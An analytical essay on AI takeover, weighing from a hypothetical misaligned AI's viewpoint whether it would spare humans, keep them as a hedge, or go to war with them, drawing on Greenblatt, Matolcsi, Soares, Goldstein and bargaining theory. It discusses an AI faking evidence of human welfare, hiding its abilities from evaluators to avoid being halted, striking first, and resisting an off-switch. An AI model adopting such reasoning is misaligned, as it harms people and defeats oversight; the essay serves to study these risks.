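In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates what an AI expanding into space would lose by keeping people alive. He thinks it would mainly lose time, because it would have to move people into shelters or hold back from boiling the oceans. He expects a delay of probably less than a month, which would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping only *uploads*, working computer copies of people's minds, might use about a trillionth.

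Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that some observer would punish the AI for killing its creators, and that the AI would lose 10% of its resources as a result. The expected loss is then one ten-millionth of its resources, and the AI should be willing to give up anything less than that to avoid the risk.

| What the AI leaves humans | Cost to the AI | Worth paying to avoid the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
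| Life as uploads | 1 in a trillion | Yes |
| Physical survival | 1 in a billion | Yes, 100 times over |
| 0.1% of all resources | 1 in 1,000 | No |
| 5% of all resources | 1 in 20 | No, the cost is 500,000 times too high |

Leaving humans 5% would be justified only if the chance of punishment were above 50%. The penalty scales as the AI grows, so growth alone doesn't weaken this protection. But the AI may become more confident that nobody is watching as it learns more about the universe.

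The calculation also leaves out observers who would reward ruthlessness. If they are 90% as likely as those who would punish it, and the stakes are the same, the expected loss falls to one in 100 million, which is still enough to justify keeping people physically alive. If they are 10% more likely than the punishers, the AI does better by killing people. The answer depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities, and nobody knows how to estimate either.

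### Meeting another civilization

The argument for "preserving progenitors", meaning an AI's creators, is based on the possibility that aliens exist. An AI that kept its creators alive could point to them as evidence that it plans ahead and tolerates weaker parties. If it had killed them, others might see it as a threat and attack it or exclude it from their alliances. Killing everyone is also irreversible, so an AI that didn't yet know what others expected of it would have a reason to wait.

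Such a meeting is fairly likely under a model that Robin Hanson and three colleagues published in 2021. It assumes that some civilizations, called "grabby", spread at a large fraction of the speed of light and visibly change every region they reach. In the model, humans see none because these civilizations are rare and young, and their light hasn't arrived yet. The model would also explain why humans appeared so early, when many stars will shine for trillions of years more. Expanding civilizations will eventually fill the places where later ones could have evolved. If humans or their AIs expanded too, they would meet another such civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, according to the model.

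The model depends on disputed assumptions about how typical humans are among intelligent beings, and it assumes that aliens want to expand. But the AI would have a reason for restraint even if it only thought the model might be right.

But the AI would also have to be extremely patient. If it gives each year 99% of the weight of the year before, a loss in 1,000 years has about 0.004% of the weight of a loss today, and a loss in 200 million years has practically none. For a penalty that far away to keep even half its weight, the AI would have to discount the future by no more than about one part in 290 million a year. An impatient AI would also lose much more by sparing people. By Toby Ord's estimate, a month's delay puts only about one in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach, but an AI with the 99% weighting above would count the same delay as a loss of about one part in 1,200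 of everything it hoped to achieve.

Aliens might not care how an AI treated humans, just as human powers have often overlooked one another's treatment of weaker peoples. Countries sometimes object to how others treat animals, but seldom with serious consequences. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over whaling and won in March 2014, yet the two countries signed a trade agreement that July.

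*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes sending a radio message that asks aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, and promises that humans would do the same for AIs that aliens built. Even if no alien received it, the message would probably end up in AI training data and might make a later AI think about such observers.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that norms of this kind may already exist. He uses "cosmic host" for any powerful beings whose preferences or agreements might set these norms, and argues that both prudence and morality could favor building an AI that follows them. He doesn't assume that the norms would put human interests first. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea assumes that aliens are rational and expansionist, and that advanced minds end up thinking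 alike.

### Does the AI's way of reasoning matter?

The three main theories of rational choice give an AI different reasons to care about distant observers.

Causal decision theory recommends the action that would cause the best results. An AI that followed it would have reason to spare people only if it expected some benefit from doing so, such as peace with aliens who found out.

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that the AI would most like to learn it will take. Sparing people could be good news, because it might suggest that AIs of this kind get along with others. But killing them could also be good news, if ruthless AIs are more likely to survive.

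Under functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if its choice determined what every agent with the same decision procedure will do. The case for preserving an AI's creators is supposed to be strongest under this theory, because an AI that spares its creators can expect similar AIs elsewhere to spare theirs.

An AI gains nothing when a distant AI spares its own creators. It would gain from a broader shared rule, such as "the strong leave the weak alone", if it might someday be the weaker side. Suppose it sees a 1% chance of meeting a stronger civilization that would otherwise take everything it has. Giving up a billionth of its resources to spare humans would then be worthwhile if its choice added more than one in ten million to the chance that the stronger civilization followed the rule. But a similar AI might follow a narrower rule that protects only other AIs.

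Functional decision theory is also controversial. A philosopher who refereed a paper on it by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he thinks the theory is wrong. Nobody knows which decision theory, if any, would describe a future AI.

### An AI that suspects a test

Simulators could reward or punish an AI much sooner than aliens could. Turchin (2021) warns unfriendly AIs in *Message to Any Future AI* that they might be in a simulation that tests their benevolence. David Matolcsi (2024) turns this idea into a detailed offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*.

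In his plan, humans who have built a safe superintelligence use a small part of their resources to simulate many worlds in which an AI is about to take over. If a simulated AI leaves people alive and free on Earth, the simulators give it ten real planets. If it harms them, it gets at most a server to run on. An AI that had just taken over the real Earth couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations. It would have to commit to sparing people before it became smart enough to find out, because the simulators would also withhold the reward from an AI that investigated first.

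If *s* is the chance that the AI is in such a simulation, sparing people brings it ten planets with probability *s* and costs it one planet with probability 1 − *s*. It should spare them if

10*s* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1/11.

So a 10% chance is enough if sparing people means giving up only one planet. But the AI may lose more than that through delay. Matolcsi cites Ord's estimate that each year of delay loses about three galaxies, which are worth far more than ten planets. If aliens were also expanding towards Earth, he thinks the loss could reach one part in 100 million of everything within reach. He argues that the simulators could still offer more, up to one part in ten million, and that enough people would consider this a fair exchange for the lives of everyone they know.

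Critics pointed out that nobody today can bind the people who would have to hand over the planets, and who might prefer to keep them once they were safe. Matolcsi shares this worry, so he wants to promise now. Another critic suggested that an AI that had taken over could run its own simulations, in which AIs that killed everyone went unpunished. A young AI would then have less reason to think that humans were testing it. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources compared with providing the rewards, and that the victorious AI would also have to offer larger rewards than humans did. An AI that simply wanted as much matter as possible wouldn't give up several planets to gain one.

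The plan also depends on the AI taking such reasoning seriously. Matolcsi accepts that the AI might refuse to give up a real planet for a reward from simulators it has never seen.

### Who would pay for humans in particular?

The simulations are one way to carry out what decision theorists call *acausal trade*. Two parties that can never communicate each predict what the other would do, and each does something the other wants because it expects the same in return. Humans who kept control of their AI could give some resources to whatever goals an AI elsewhere had, in return for its restraint toward the people there. Such humans might exist if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, because history would keep splitting into branches, and AI might go well in some of them.

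Soares doubts that they would have enough to offer. In a reply to Matolcsi, he says the branches with surviving humans may be extremely rare compared with those where AI takes over. If survival required the equivalent of 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, there would be only one surviving branch for about every 4 × 10²² lost ones. Even if the survivors gave up everything, they couldn't secure even one star for each lost population. Civilizations that split off much earlier might be more common, but they would have many more lost populations to rescue. They would also face competing offers. An AI in another branch might offer paperclips in exchange for staples, and the AI on Earth would accept whichever offer gave it the most.

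Matolcsi replied that small accidents, such as a different child being born or a crucial researcher staying healthy for another month, can change history far more than this suggests. If 75 such accidents made no difference, he argued, Soares's own career in AI safety would make almost none either. Soares agreed that 75 chance events could very likely have saved humanity if they had started 50 years ago, but guessed that it would now take more to save a world already doomed. They therefore disagree partly about when humanity's fate was or will be settled, and about how much people in other branches would care about those born after the split.

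Soares thinks nearby aliens are at least as likely to be the buyers, and that they might buy records of human minds. An AI could then scan everyone's brain, let the people die, and keep the scans in case a buyer appeared, which might never happen. This would take fewer resources than keeping anyone alive.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes made the related objection that some buyers might want free humans with a star of their own, but others might want unaltered humans in storage or in a comfortable zoo. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people would consider nearly as bad as death. He may be right, but the highest bidder could still want something much worse than what people would choose for themselves.

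### How many people might survive a takeover

Greenblatt uses these possibilities to estimate what would happen if AIs with goals their developers didn't intend seized effectively all power. He expects about 50% of people to die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls these numbers rough guesses about a very speculative topic.

He considers industrial growth the largest danger. AIs that had no reason to keep people alive would kill them as a side effect of building, but he thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight reason. They might care a little about people, or someone else might give them something in return for sparing people. He sees about a 20% chance that a slight reason wouldn't be enough, perhaps because the AIs were impatient or racing one another. He estimates a 15% chance that growth causes extinction, and expects it to kill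 about 30% of people on average. In a later comment, he raised his estimate of the chance that growth kills most people from about 25% to perhaps 35%.

Greenblatt expects most of the other deaths to come from the takeover itself. If growth doesn't cause extinction, he estimates that the fighting and other steps to secure power would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He adds a 4% chance of extinction because an AI actively wants people dead or wants to alter them beyond recognition.

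Rewards from distant parties would do little to prevent deaths during a takeover. If killing most people raised an AI's chance of success from 99% to 99.1%, its expected gain would be a thousandth of everything at stake. That is a million times more than the billionth it might use to keep people alive later. An AI could therefore kill billions of people to win and then preserve the rest.

Only part of Greenblatt's optimism comes from unknown observers. When asked how much of the AIs' reason to spare people would come from trade and how much from their own kindness, he guessed 60% trade and 40% kindness. If the AIs care about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome, he thinks it about 75% likely that outside parties would make it worthwhile for the AIs to use more than one ten-billionth of their resources on human survival. If an AI cared about people for their own sake,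 that would be a separate protection, because it would hold even if the AI had nothing to lose from conflict.

### What could an observer learn from living humans?

An AI could kill everyone and invent evidence that they were thriving. It could also keep people alive but alter their brains so that they always seemed happy. Observers who expected this might ignore such evidence, and then the AI would have no reason to produce it.

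Faking might not be worth the risk, though, because keeping people alive would take so few resources. In the example with a one-in-a-million chance of punishment, the AI saves at most a billionth of its resources by faking, while the expected penalty for killing people is one ten-millionth of them. Faking is worthwhile only if the AI thinks observers would see through it less than 1% of the time. It might well think so if it expected to meet less advanced aliens, but it couldn't be sure in advance that they would be less advanced. An AI that really had kept people alive could invite visitors and leave records that would be hard to forge.

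Honesty is attractive to an AI partly because it takes so few resources, but this also makes it weak evidence of trustworthiness. A ruthless AI would also give up a billionth of its resources to look trustworthy. Suppose an alien thinks that an AI is equally likely to be trustworthy or ruthless, that 99% of trustworthy AIs spare their creators, and that 90% of ruthless ones do too, for the sake of appearances. Finding the creators alive would raise the alien's estimate that the AI is trustworthy from 50% to only 52%, while finding them dead would lower it to 9%. An AI could therefore lose far more of the alien's trust by killing its creators than it would gain by sparing them.

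Aliens might have better evidence if they could inspect the AI's code, as AIs on Earth might do with one another. But showing its code to a stranger of unknown strength could expose the AI's weaknesses, so it might prefer to point to how it treated its creators. Giving them far more than survival could make that evidence more convincing. A gift of 5% of everything would show real restraint, but in the example the AI would give up 500,000 times the penalty that the gift helped it avoid.

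### Alive, but not in charge

A tiny share of an AI's resources could still make people very rich. Greenblatt notes that for a patient AI, giving humans a whole star in the long run would be a far smaller loss than the short delay needed to keep them alive. Whether humans got a star would depend on what the observers wanted. If the observers cared only that an AI's creators still existed, the AI could satisfy them by keeping people in shelters. Many people might consider living there for thousands of years, with no say over anything, worse than death.

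An AI that left people free could lose much more than a star, because they might build a rival. If there were a one-in-a-million chance of a rival that eventually took half of everything, the expected loss would be one two-millionth of everything, five times the penalty in the earlier example. The AI would do better to keep people alive under supervision and take away their computers.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future of this general kind, in which humanity survives with a tiny fraction of what it could have had. It places humanity's chance of getting more in the transitional period, before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. During that period, humans can still offer or withhold things, and they don't have to rely on unknown observers to bargain for them.

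## Is it worth keeping humans as a hedge?

An AI might keep some humans as insurance, even if it were sure nobody would ever learn how it had treated them. It can't foresee everything that might go wrong with its machines, or everything it might one day want, and if it kills everyone it may be unable to bring humans back. The *hedge value* of humans is what this insurance is worth to the AI, and it is part of *k* in the bargaining model.

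### The value of not deciding yet

Economists worked out the logic of such decisions in the 1970s while studying land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered when to develop a wild area that nobody could restore afterwards. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners often replace uncertain future benefits with their averages and then compare the totals. This leads them to destroy such places too readily, because it leaves out the value of what they could learn by waiting.

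Suppose developing a forest brings 20 now and 100 later. Preserving it brings 10 now and either 160 later, if the forest turns out to contain something valuable such as useful genes, or 20 later, if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely.

| Choice | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Develop now | 20 + 100 = 120 |
| Preserve forever | 10 + 90 = 100 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then develop | 10 + 100 = 110 |
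| Wait, learn what the forest contains, then choose | 10 + ½(160) + ½(100) = 140 |

A planner who compares only the first two rows will develop at once. Waiting is better if the planner will learn what the forest contains, and worse otherwise. The *option value* is the difference of 30 between the last two rows. If *V* and *D* are the later benefits of preserving and developing, and E stands for the average,

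option value = E[max(*V*, *D*)] − max(E[*V*], E[*D*]).

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the value of keeping an option open while learning more is never negative, because a planner can ignore useless information. This holds even if the planner doesn't dislike risk.

For an AI, killing everyone corresponds to developing the forest. Turchin points out that an AI can choose between sparing and killing humans later only if it spares them now. But according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, waiting has option value only if the benefits are uncertain, the act is irreversible, and waiting brings new information. An AI might learn all it needed to know about its uses for humans within a few years, after which waiting would have no option value. Killing everyone might also be partly reversible if the AI could recreate people from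 stored DNA, much as a different kind of forest can grow back after farmers clear the original.

The OECD also discusses climate policy, a harder case because waiting can do permanent damage too. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't get back, but the planet warms irreversibly in the meantime. An AI would face the same difficulty if humans could do it lasting harm while it waited.

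Option value can also be small compared with everything else at stake. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests, by Bulte and colleagues, in which option value mattered considerably less than correctly pricing the forests' ordinary benefits.

### What could humans do for an AI that doesn't need their work?

An AI might keep humans to restart or repair its machines. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, whose author worked on Google's data center hardware, argues that an AI would want humans around because machines break all the time and the supply chain behind them is hard to replace. That reason doesn't apply to an AI that needs no human workers, since it can do its own repairs. The essay's other reason still applies: humans are a form of intelligence with very different weaknesses, so they might still be working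 after something had stopped every machine.

Under Cotra's test, AIs are self-sufficient if they could carry on after every human suddenly died. An AI could pass this test and still have nobody to restart it if every machine suddenly stopped. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Many couldn't start up properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. An AI whose robots all ran the same software could have a similar failure with no technicians left to repair them.

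A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist who thinks human extinction is the most likely outcome, sees this kind of caretaking as the one realistic way for people to survive alongside an AI devoted to a single task. The essay's examples of disasters are severe solar flares, electromagnetic pulses and system-wide malfunctions. The essayist concedes that the AI could almost certainly build machines for the same job, so humans would be an extra backup at best.

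Humans might not be a very good hedge. If machines grow people's food and pump their water, a failure of every machine will leave people struggling to survive before they can repair anything. They may also lack the skills to make repairs. AI Impacts argues that a robot with hands as good as a person's still wouldn't have a technician's skills, because those are hard to learn. A person who has never worked in a power station would lack them too, and once machines do all the work, nobody will have worked in one. People would also have to want the AI back, and if it had taken their property and freedom, they might prefer to leave it switched off.

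Human technicians would probably be most valuable to an AI just after a takeover. AI Impacts notes that if an AI tested beforehand whether it could manufacture chips or maintain its own power grid, there would be a high risk that humans would notice. It might therefore seize power without being sure that it could manage without human workers. Keeping the technicians would protect it if it turned out to need them, but they would become less necessary with every year in which it ran everything successfully.

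Humans could also be a source of information about how evolved minds work, even for an AI that doesn't need their labor. Turchin suggests that an AI could use humans to simulate the human past and learn how AIs come into existence, which might help it predict what other civilizations' AIs are like. He adds that each person has a lot of unique information that might be almost impossible to reconstruct.

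An AI could gather most of the information it wants about humans once and keep it, and each extra person it studied would add less. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate how common a trait is to within about one percentage point, and a sample of a million narrows that to a tenth of a point. Larger numbers matter mainly for studying rare traits. If one person in a million carries a particular genetic variant, about 8,000 people now alive have it, but there is a 99% chance that nobody in a random group of 10,000 does. An AI's curiosity wouldn't guarantee people a good life either, since an AI that wanted to know how societies respond to famine might cause one.

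Finally, humans might meet a need that the AI hasn't foreseen. Turchin argues that a mature AI could find uses for humans that a young one can't see. Labor independence doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what the AI already relies on. However, as the AI grew more capable, it might discover new needs but would also get better at meeting them without humans.

Nate Soares illustrates this second point with cows. People keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow good meat, there may be far fewer cows. To be worth keeping, humans would likewise have to meet the AI's new need better than anything else it could make from the same resources.

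### Working out the balance

Keeping humans as a hedge pays if

chance of disaster × share lost × part humans could save > upkeep + expected harm.

Each side is a share of the AI's resources. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster in which the AI would lose everything, and humans could save 10% of what it would otherwise lose. The hedge is then worth

1/10,000 × 1 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

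of the AI's resources. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

Keeping people alive could take much less than that. Turchin estimates that a space habitat would need about 10 tons of material per person, or 100 billion tons for everyone. That is less than one part in 100 billion of the solid matter that an AI could easily reach in the solar system, and a million times less than the hedge is worth in this example. But if humans needed 5% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, the AI would give up 5,000 times what the hedge is worth by leaving them that much.

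The value of keeping humans as a hedge is a share of whatever the AI has, so at first it grows with the AI's resources, like a scaling cost. Expansion into space would eventually reduce this value. A solar storm can't reach machines around another star, so only a flaw shared by all the machines could stop them all, and people on Earth could do little to restart machines many light-years away.

Any other backup also reduces the value of keeping humans as a hedge. Suppose spare robots in a sealed vault could fully restore the AI after 95% of disasters. Humans would then matter only in the remaining 5%, so that value would fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2 million.

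### Humans who could build a rival

Soares raises the main objection to keeping humans as a hedge, which is that they might build a rival superintelligence. He thinks it would probably be easier for the AI to kill them than to secure all its infrastructure against whatever they built next.

A small danger from humans is enough to cancel the hedge's value. If there is a 1 in 50,000 chance that humans build a rival that eventually takes half of the AI's resources, the AI's expected loss is 1 part in 100,000 of its resources, which equals the whole value of the hedge in the example.

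Turchin replies that an AI could protect itself without killing anyone, by building infrastructure that no human weapon could damage. He adds that an attempt at mass killing would provoke far more resistance and make humans more likely to switch the AI off. His first argument is stronger for bombs than for a rival AI, which could also grow. But a dominant AI would have a long head start, and it could watch for the large data centers that its rivals would probably need. It might reduce the danger to well below 1 in 50,000 while leaving people alive.

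It would be harder to restrict humans enough to make them safe without making them useless as a hedge. People who know enough about chips, power and software to restart a failed AI are also the most likely to build a new one. If a restriction halves both their usefulness and the danger, a hedge that wasn't worth having before still isn't. Restrictions help only if they reduce the danger by a larger proportion than the usefulness. This seems possible to some extent, since an electrician can restart a power station without knowing how to train a superintelligence.

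However, a disaster that stopped all the AI's machines would also stop it from watching people, who could then build a replacement with goals they preferred or decide to live without one. The AI would therefore lose control of them in the situation it had kept them for.

A. Nobody's proposed solution is to make people want the AI back. They would live in comfort, rely on the AI for everything they needed, and repair it out of self-interest. A. Nobody prefers this to forced obedience or genetic modification, which might damage the ability to improvise that makes humans useful in an emergency. But the more people rely on the AI for food and water, the less likely they are to survive its failure long enough to repair it.

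### What cheaper substitutes would lose

An AI could store human DNA instead of keeping humans. People's genomes are so similar that a computer can record one person's in about 4 megabytes, as a list of differences from a standard genome. The genomes of everyone alive would fit into roughly 32,000 terabytes, about a third of the data that Yandex's customers may have lost in the Ukrainian strikes. The AI could also store films, books, medical records and perhaps scans of people's brains.

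An archive of human DNA and brain scans would preserve much of what the AI might want to study. But it would be useless if every machine failed, because nothing would be left to turn the DNA into people or run the scans. Even with working machines, the AI would need about twenty years to raise a skilled adult from an embryo.

Records also leave out whatever nobody knew was important. In the 2000s, the United States needed more Fogbank, a secret material it had last made for nuclear warheads in the 1980s. Engineers followed the old process as well as they could, but the product wasn't right. They eventually discovered that the process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern methods removed. The original workers hadn't known it mattered, so they hadn't written it down. An archive of humanity could have similar gaps, and the AI might notice them only when it needed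 what was missing.

A small confined population would preserve living people, and Turchin thinks a space base of a few thousand tons or less could hold a small group. The writer A. Nobody expects an AI to prefer the smallest workable number, because fewer people use fewer resources and are easier to watch. The essay also describes two weaknesses in this arrangement: limits on having children could cause lasting unrest, and an AI that controlled its caretakers too tightly might leave them unable to do their job.

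People in a space base would probably die soon after the machines supplying their air failed. A few thousand people on Earth could farm, but they couldn't master all the trades needed to make chips. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages would disappear, along with many rare genes. But a group of 10,000 that grew by 3% a year would reach 8 billion in about 460 years. A patient AI might therefore see killing almost everyone as a loss it could mostly reverse, although it couldn't bring back the people who had died.

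More varied machines would be an alternative to humans as a backup. Airbus, for example, fits airliners with flight-control computers that have different processors and separately written software, so that one fault is less likely to disable them all. An AI could vary its robots in the same way and keep some of them switched off in shielded vaults.

Separately designed backups can still fail together. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran a million tests on each. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated. An AI that designed all its own backups might likewise build the same blind spot into all of them. Humans might notice something it couldn't, although an AI that had learned mainly from human writing could share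 some of their blind spots. A machine that thought differently enough to be an independent check might also have different goals, and the AI would then have to fear it for the same reason it fears humans.

### Many free people or a few dependent ones?

The best arrangement for the AI depends on how quickly people become less useful and less dangerous as it restricts them. In the illustration below, the chance of disaster is still 1 in 10,000, and a human-built rival would take half of everything. The values are in millionths of the AI's resources. Upkeep is too small to matter for an AI that is expanding into space.

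| Whom the AI keeps | Part they could save | Hedge value | Chance that they build a rival | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billions of free people | 10% | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | −40 |
| Billions who support themselves but have no advanced computers | 5% | 5 | 1 in 1 million | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 people living in the same way | 1% | 1 | 1 in 100 million | 0.005 | About 1 |
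| 10,000 people in a habitat run by the AI's machines | 0% | 0 | Almost none | Almost 0 | About 0 |

With these numbers, the AI does best by keeping billions of people who can feed themselves but can't easily replace it. This result is fragile, because if restrictions reduced the chance of a rival among those billions only to 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would rise to 5 and cancel the hedge value, and the AI would do better to keep 10,000 people. Watching billions of people closely enough is also much harder than watching a small group.

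The other two uses favor small numbers more clearly. A few thousand dependent people and a good archive would give the AI most of the information it could get from billions. They would also let it raise more people later if it found a new use for them.

An AI that kept humans as a hedge would therefore probably keep a few rather than many. To be useful after a disaster, they would need farmland, tools and practice in running things for themselves, so they might have more everyday independence than people the AI kept only for study. They would still have no say over advanced technology. If the AI learned to build machines that didn't share its weaknesses, it would have little reason to keep even these few people.

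## Why might war happen even if it is costly to both sides?

Governments have often fought wars that left both sides worse off than a settlement would have, and an AI and humans could do the same. In his paper on whether AI and humanity will go to war, Goldstein argues that three common causes of war would be unusually strong between them. The two sides may disagree about who would win, the AI's power may grow too fast for its promises to be believable, and they may lack the focal points that help enemies keep a war limited.

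His argument covers only AIs of roughly human-level power, because he expects much stronger ones to lose little from conflict. These causes of war therefore matter most before any AI is dominant. Once an AI is certain to win and everyone knows it, the two sides have little left to disagree about, and the AI's chance of winning can't rise any further. But humans who see that time coming may decide to fight while they still have a chance of winning.

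### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose a war would destroy 10% of everything at stake. Humans think the AI has a 30% chance of winning, while the AI thinks it has a 45% chance. The AI will then accept no less than 40.5% of the total, and humans will offer no more than 37%, so no deal is possible. If the war would destroy 30%, a deal would be possible despite the same disagreement, because the AI would accept as little as 31.5% and humans would offer up to 51%.

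Goldstein expects the odds of winning a war between humans and AI to be very hard to estimate. A score on a test of AI abilities doesn't translate into a chance of victory, and no AI has ever fought a war against humans. Much of the fighting might be digital, and biological weapons may not harm machines. AIs also decide much faster than people, behave unexpectedly in new situations, and work in ways that their developers can't fully explain.

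Uncertainty alone needn't cause a war, because both sides could be equally unsure. Goldstein adds that AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, that people may refuse to believe that a machine they think of as a servant could beat them, and that both sides may bluff. He suggests better tests of military ability, war games, and more research into how AIs make decisions.

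Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that rational opponents would never fight over such a disagreement. They imagine two people who each roll a die in secret and can then bet on having the higher number. Both pay a small fee if they bet, and either can refuse. A player with a four might like the odds, but an opponent with a three or less wouldn't bet, so a four can't win. Once both players realize this, a five can't win either, and two sixes would only tie and cost both players the fee, so nobody should bet. In the same way, if both sides are willing to fight, each should realize that it has probably overestimated its chances. Goldstein cites this paper on the dangers of overconfidence, although Fey and Ramsay argue that mutual overconfidence can't explain war by itself.

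Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that the result depends on assuming that either side can impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. They describe a different way for uncertainty to cause war, which can be applied to AI. For example, humans might not know whether an AI has a 60% or a 30% chance of winning a war that would cost each side 5% of the total. A strong AI would accept 55%, and a weak one would accept 25%. If humans offer 55%, they keep 45% for certain. If they offer 25%, they keep 75% when the AI is weak, but when it is strong they get a war worth only 35% to them.

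The low offer is the better gamble for humans unless they think the AI is more than 75% likely to be strong. If war would cost each side 15% instead, that threshold falls to 50%. Higher costs make humans more careful, but some risk of war remains as long as a strong AI would rather fight than accept nothing.

Removing the uncertainty would help, but the AI may not want to. Mohseni considers an AI that humans would halt if they knew how capable it was. If evaluators have a 60% chance of catching an AI that hides its abilities, and being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the AI, it will hide them if it loses less than 4 by doing so. This applies even to an AI that cares about people, as long as it values continuing. Hiding its abilities is therefore not evidence that an AI has bad intentions, but it could lead humans to make an offer that the AI is strong enough to refuse.

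### When the AI's power is growing

War can also break out when both sides know the odds exactly. In a *commitment problem*, both would gain from a deal, but at least one can't trust the other to keep it later.

A simple calculation based on Powell's work shows how this could happen. There are two periods, each with one unit of resources to divide. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.3 in the first period and 0.95 in the second. If war breaks out in the first period, the winner takes everything in both periods, and the damage lasts through both.

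If the war destroys 10%, humans expect 0.7 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.26 from fighting at once. Under peace, they can get at most the whole unit in the first period. In the second period, they would get only 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 from a war, so an AI that dictates the terms will offer no more than that. Humans fight because peace is worth at most about 1.05 to them.

| Share that war destroys | Fighting now | Most that peace can bring if the AI dictates later terms | Most that peace can bring if humans dictate later terms |
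|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.26 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| 30% | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.34 |

At 10%, both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans, say, 1.3 of the 2 units, because the AI expects only 0.54 from war. But humans can't get more than 1 in the first period, so the AI would have to promise them 0.3 in the second. By then it could expect 0.855 from fighting, so it would concede no more than 0.145. Humans can foresee that the AI would break the promise.

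At 30%, peace is possible but lopsided. If the AI will dictate terms later, it has to leave humans about 95% of the first period's resources to stop them from attacking. It would agree to this because it could then take almost everything in the second period.

A longer future makes peace harder to keep. Let Δ be the rise in the AI's chance of winning and *d* the share that war destroys. Powell shows that if the future is unlimited and both sides care almost as much about later periods as about the present, war follows when

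Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

With a rise of 0.65, humans would fight unless the war destroyed at least about 39%, so 30% would no longer be enough to deter them. The 39% threshold assumes that humans later get the best terms the AI would accept. If the AI dictated the terms, sufficiently patient humans would fight no matter how destructive the war was.

Whether war happens also depends on how quickly the AI's chance of winning rises. Suppose both sides value each year 90% as much as the year before, war destroys 10% of resources, and humans always get the best terms the AI would accept. Fighting now is then worth 6.3 to humans. Peace is worth 2.3 if the AI's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.95 in one year, about 5 if the rise takes five years, and 6.7 if it takes ten. Of these, only the ten-year rise makes peace better for humans than war. A slower rise can therefore prevent war, but humans still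 end up with at most 14.5% of resources.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a fast rise: AIs improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain an ability suddenly, and they may increasingly improve themselves. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the sudden gains come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement until a model gets a whole answer right. But victory in war can also be all-or-nothing, so even steady improvement could suddenly raise the AI's chance of winning.

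Goldstein proposes limits on how fast AI abilities grow and on AIs improving other AIs, but these limits would also be something to fight over. If humans let an AI improve itself or remove its off-switch, it becomes harder to resist the next time it wants something. He sees no obvious compromise, because even limited self-improvement shifts some power. Powell's discussion of this problem is a little more hopeful. He describes a result of Fearon's in which two states never fight over territory that makes its owner stronger, as long as each small concession changes the balance only slightly. The weaker side keeps giving way because no single step is worth a war. Humans might likewise surrender control of an AI peacefully, a little at a time.

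An off-switch is harder to give up in small steps, since it either works or it doesn't. But Powell argues that even something indivisible can be shared by lottery. If the AI has a 30% chance of winning a war over the switch, a lottery with the same odds would give each side the same chance of getting its way without the damage. The two sides would still need a way to make the loser accept the result.

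### Striking first

If the AI expects humans to attack while it is weak, it has a reason to attack first. In the two-period example with 10% damage, a human attack leaves the AI with an expected 0.54. If surprise would raise its chance of winning from 30% to 40%, attacking first is worth 0.72. Peace would give the AI at least 0.855, but that isn't an option if humans are about to attack.

The advantage of surprise can cause a war even when power isn't shifting. Suppose the AI has a 36% chance of winning if it strikes first and a 24% chance if humans do. If war would destroy 10% of what's at stake, the AI won't accept a share below 32.4% and humans won't leave it more than 31.6%, so no division satisfies both. If war would destroy 30%, any AI share from about 25% to 47% would satisfy both.

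The condition for war has the same form in all three cases. Δ is either the difference between the two sides' estimates of the AI's chance of winning, the increase in that chance over time, or the amount that striking first changes it.

| Share that war destroys | Difference in the chance of winning that leads to war |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | More than 11 points |
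| 30% | More than 43 points |
| 35% | More than 54 points |

In the first example of a war with an AI, the damage fell from 35% to 5% once human labor lost its value. That would lower the threshold from 54 points to 5, so a much smaller misjudgment or shift in power could start a war. The costs that remain can raise the threshold again. If the AI also stood to lose 3% through a damaged reputation or a lost hedge, it would be about 8 points.

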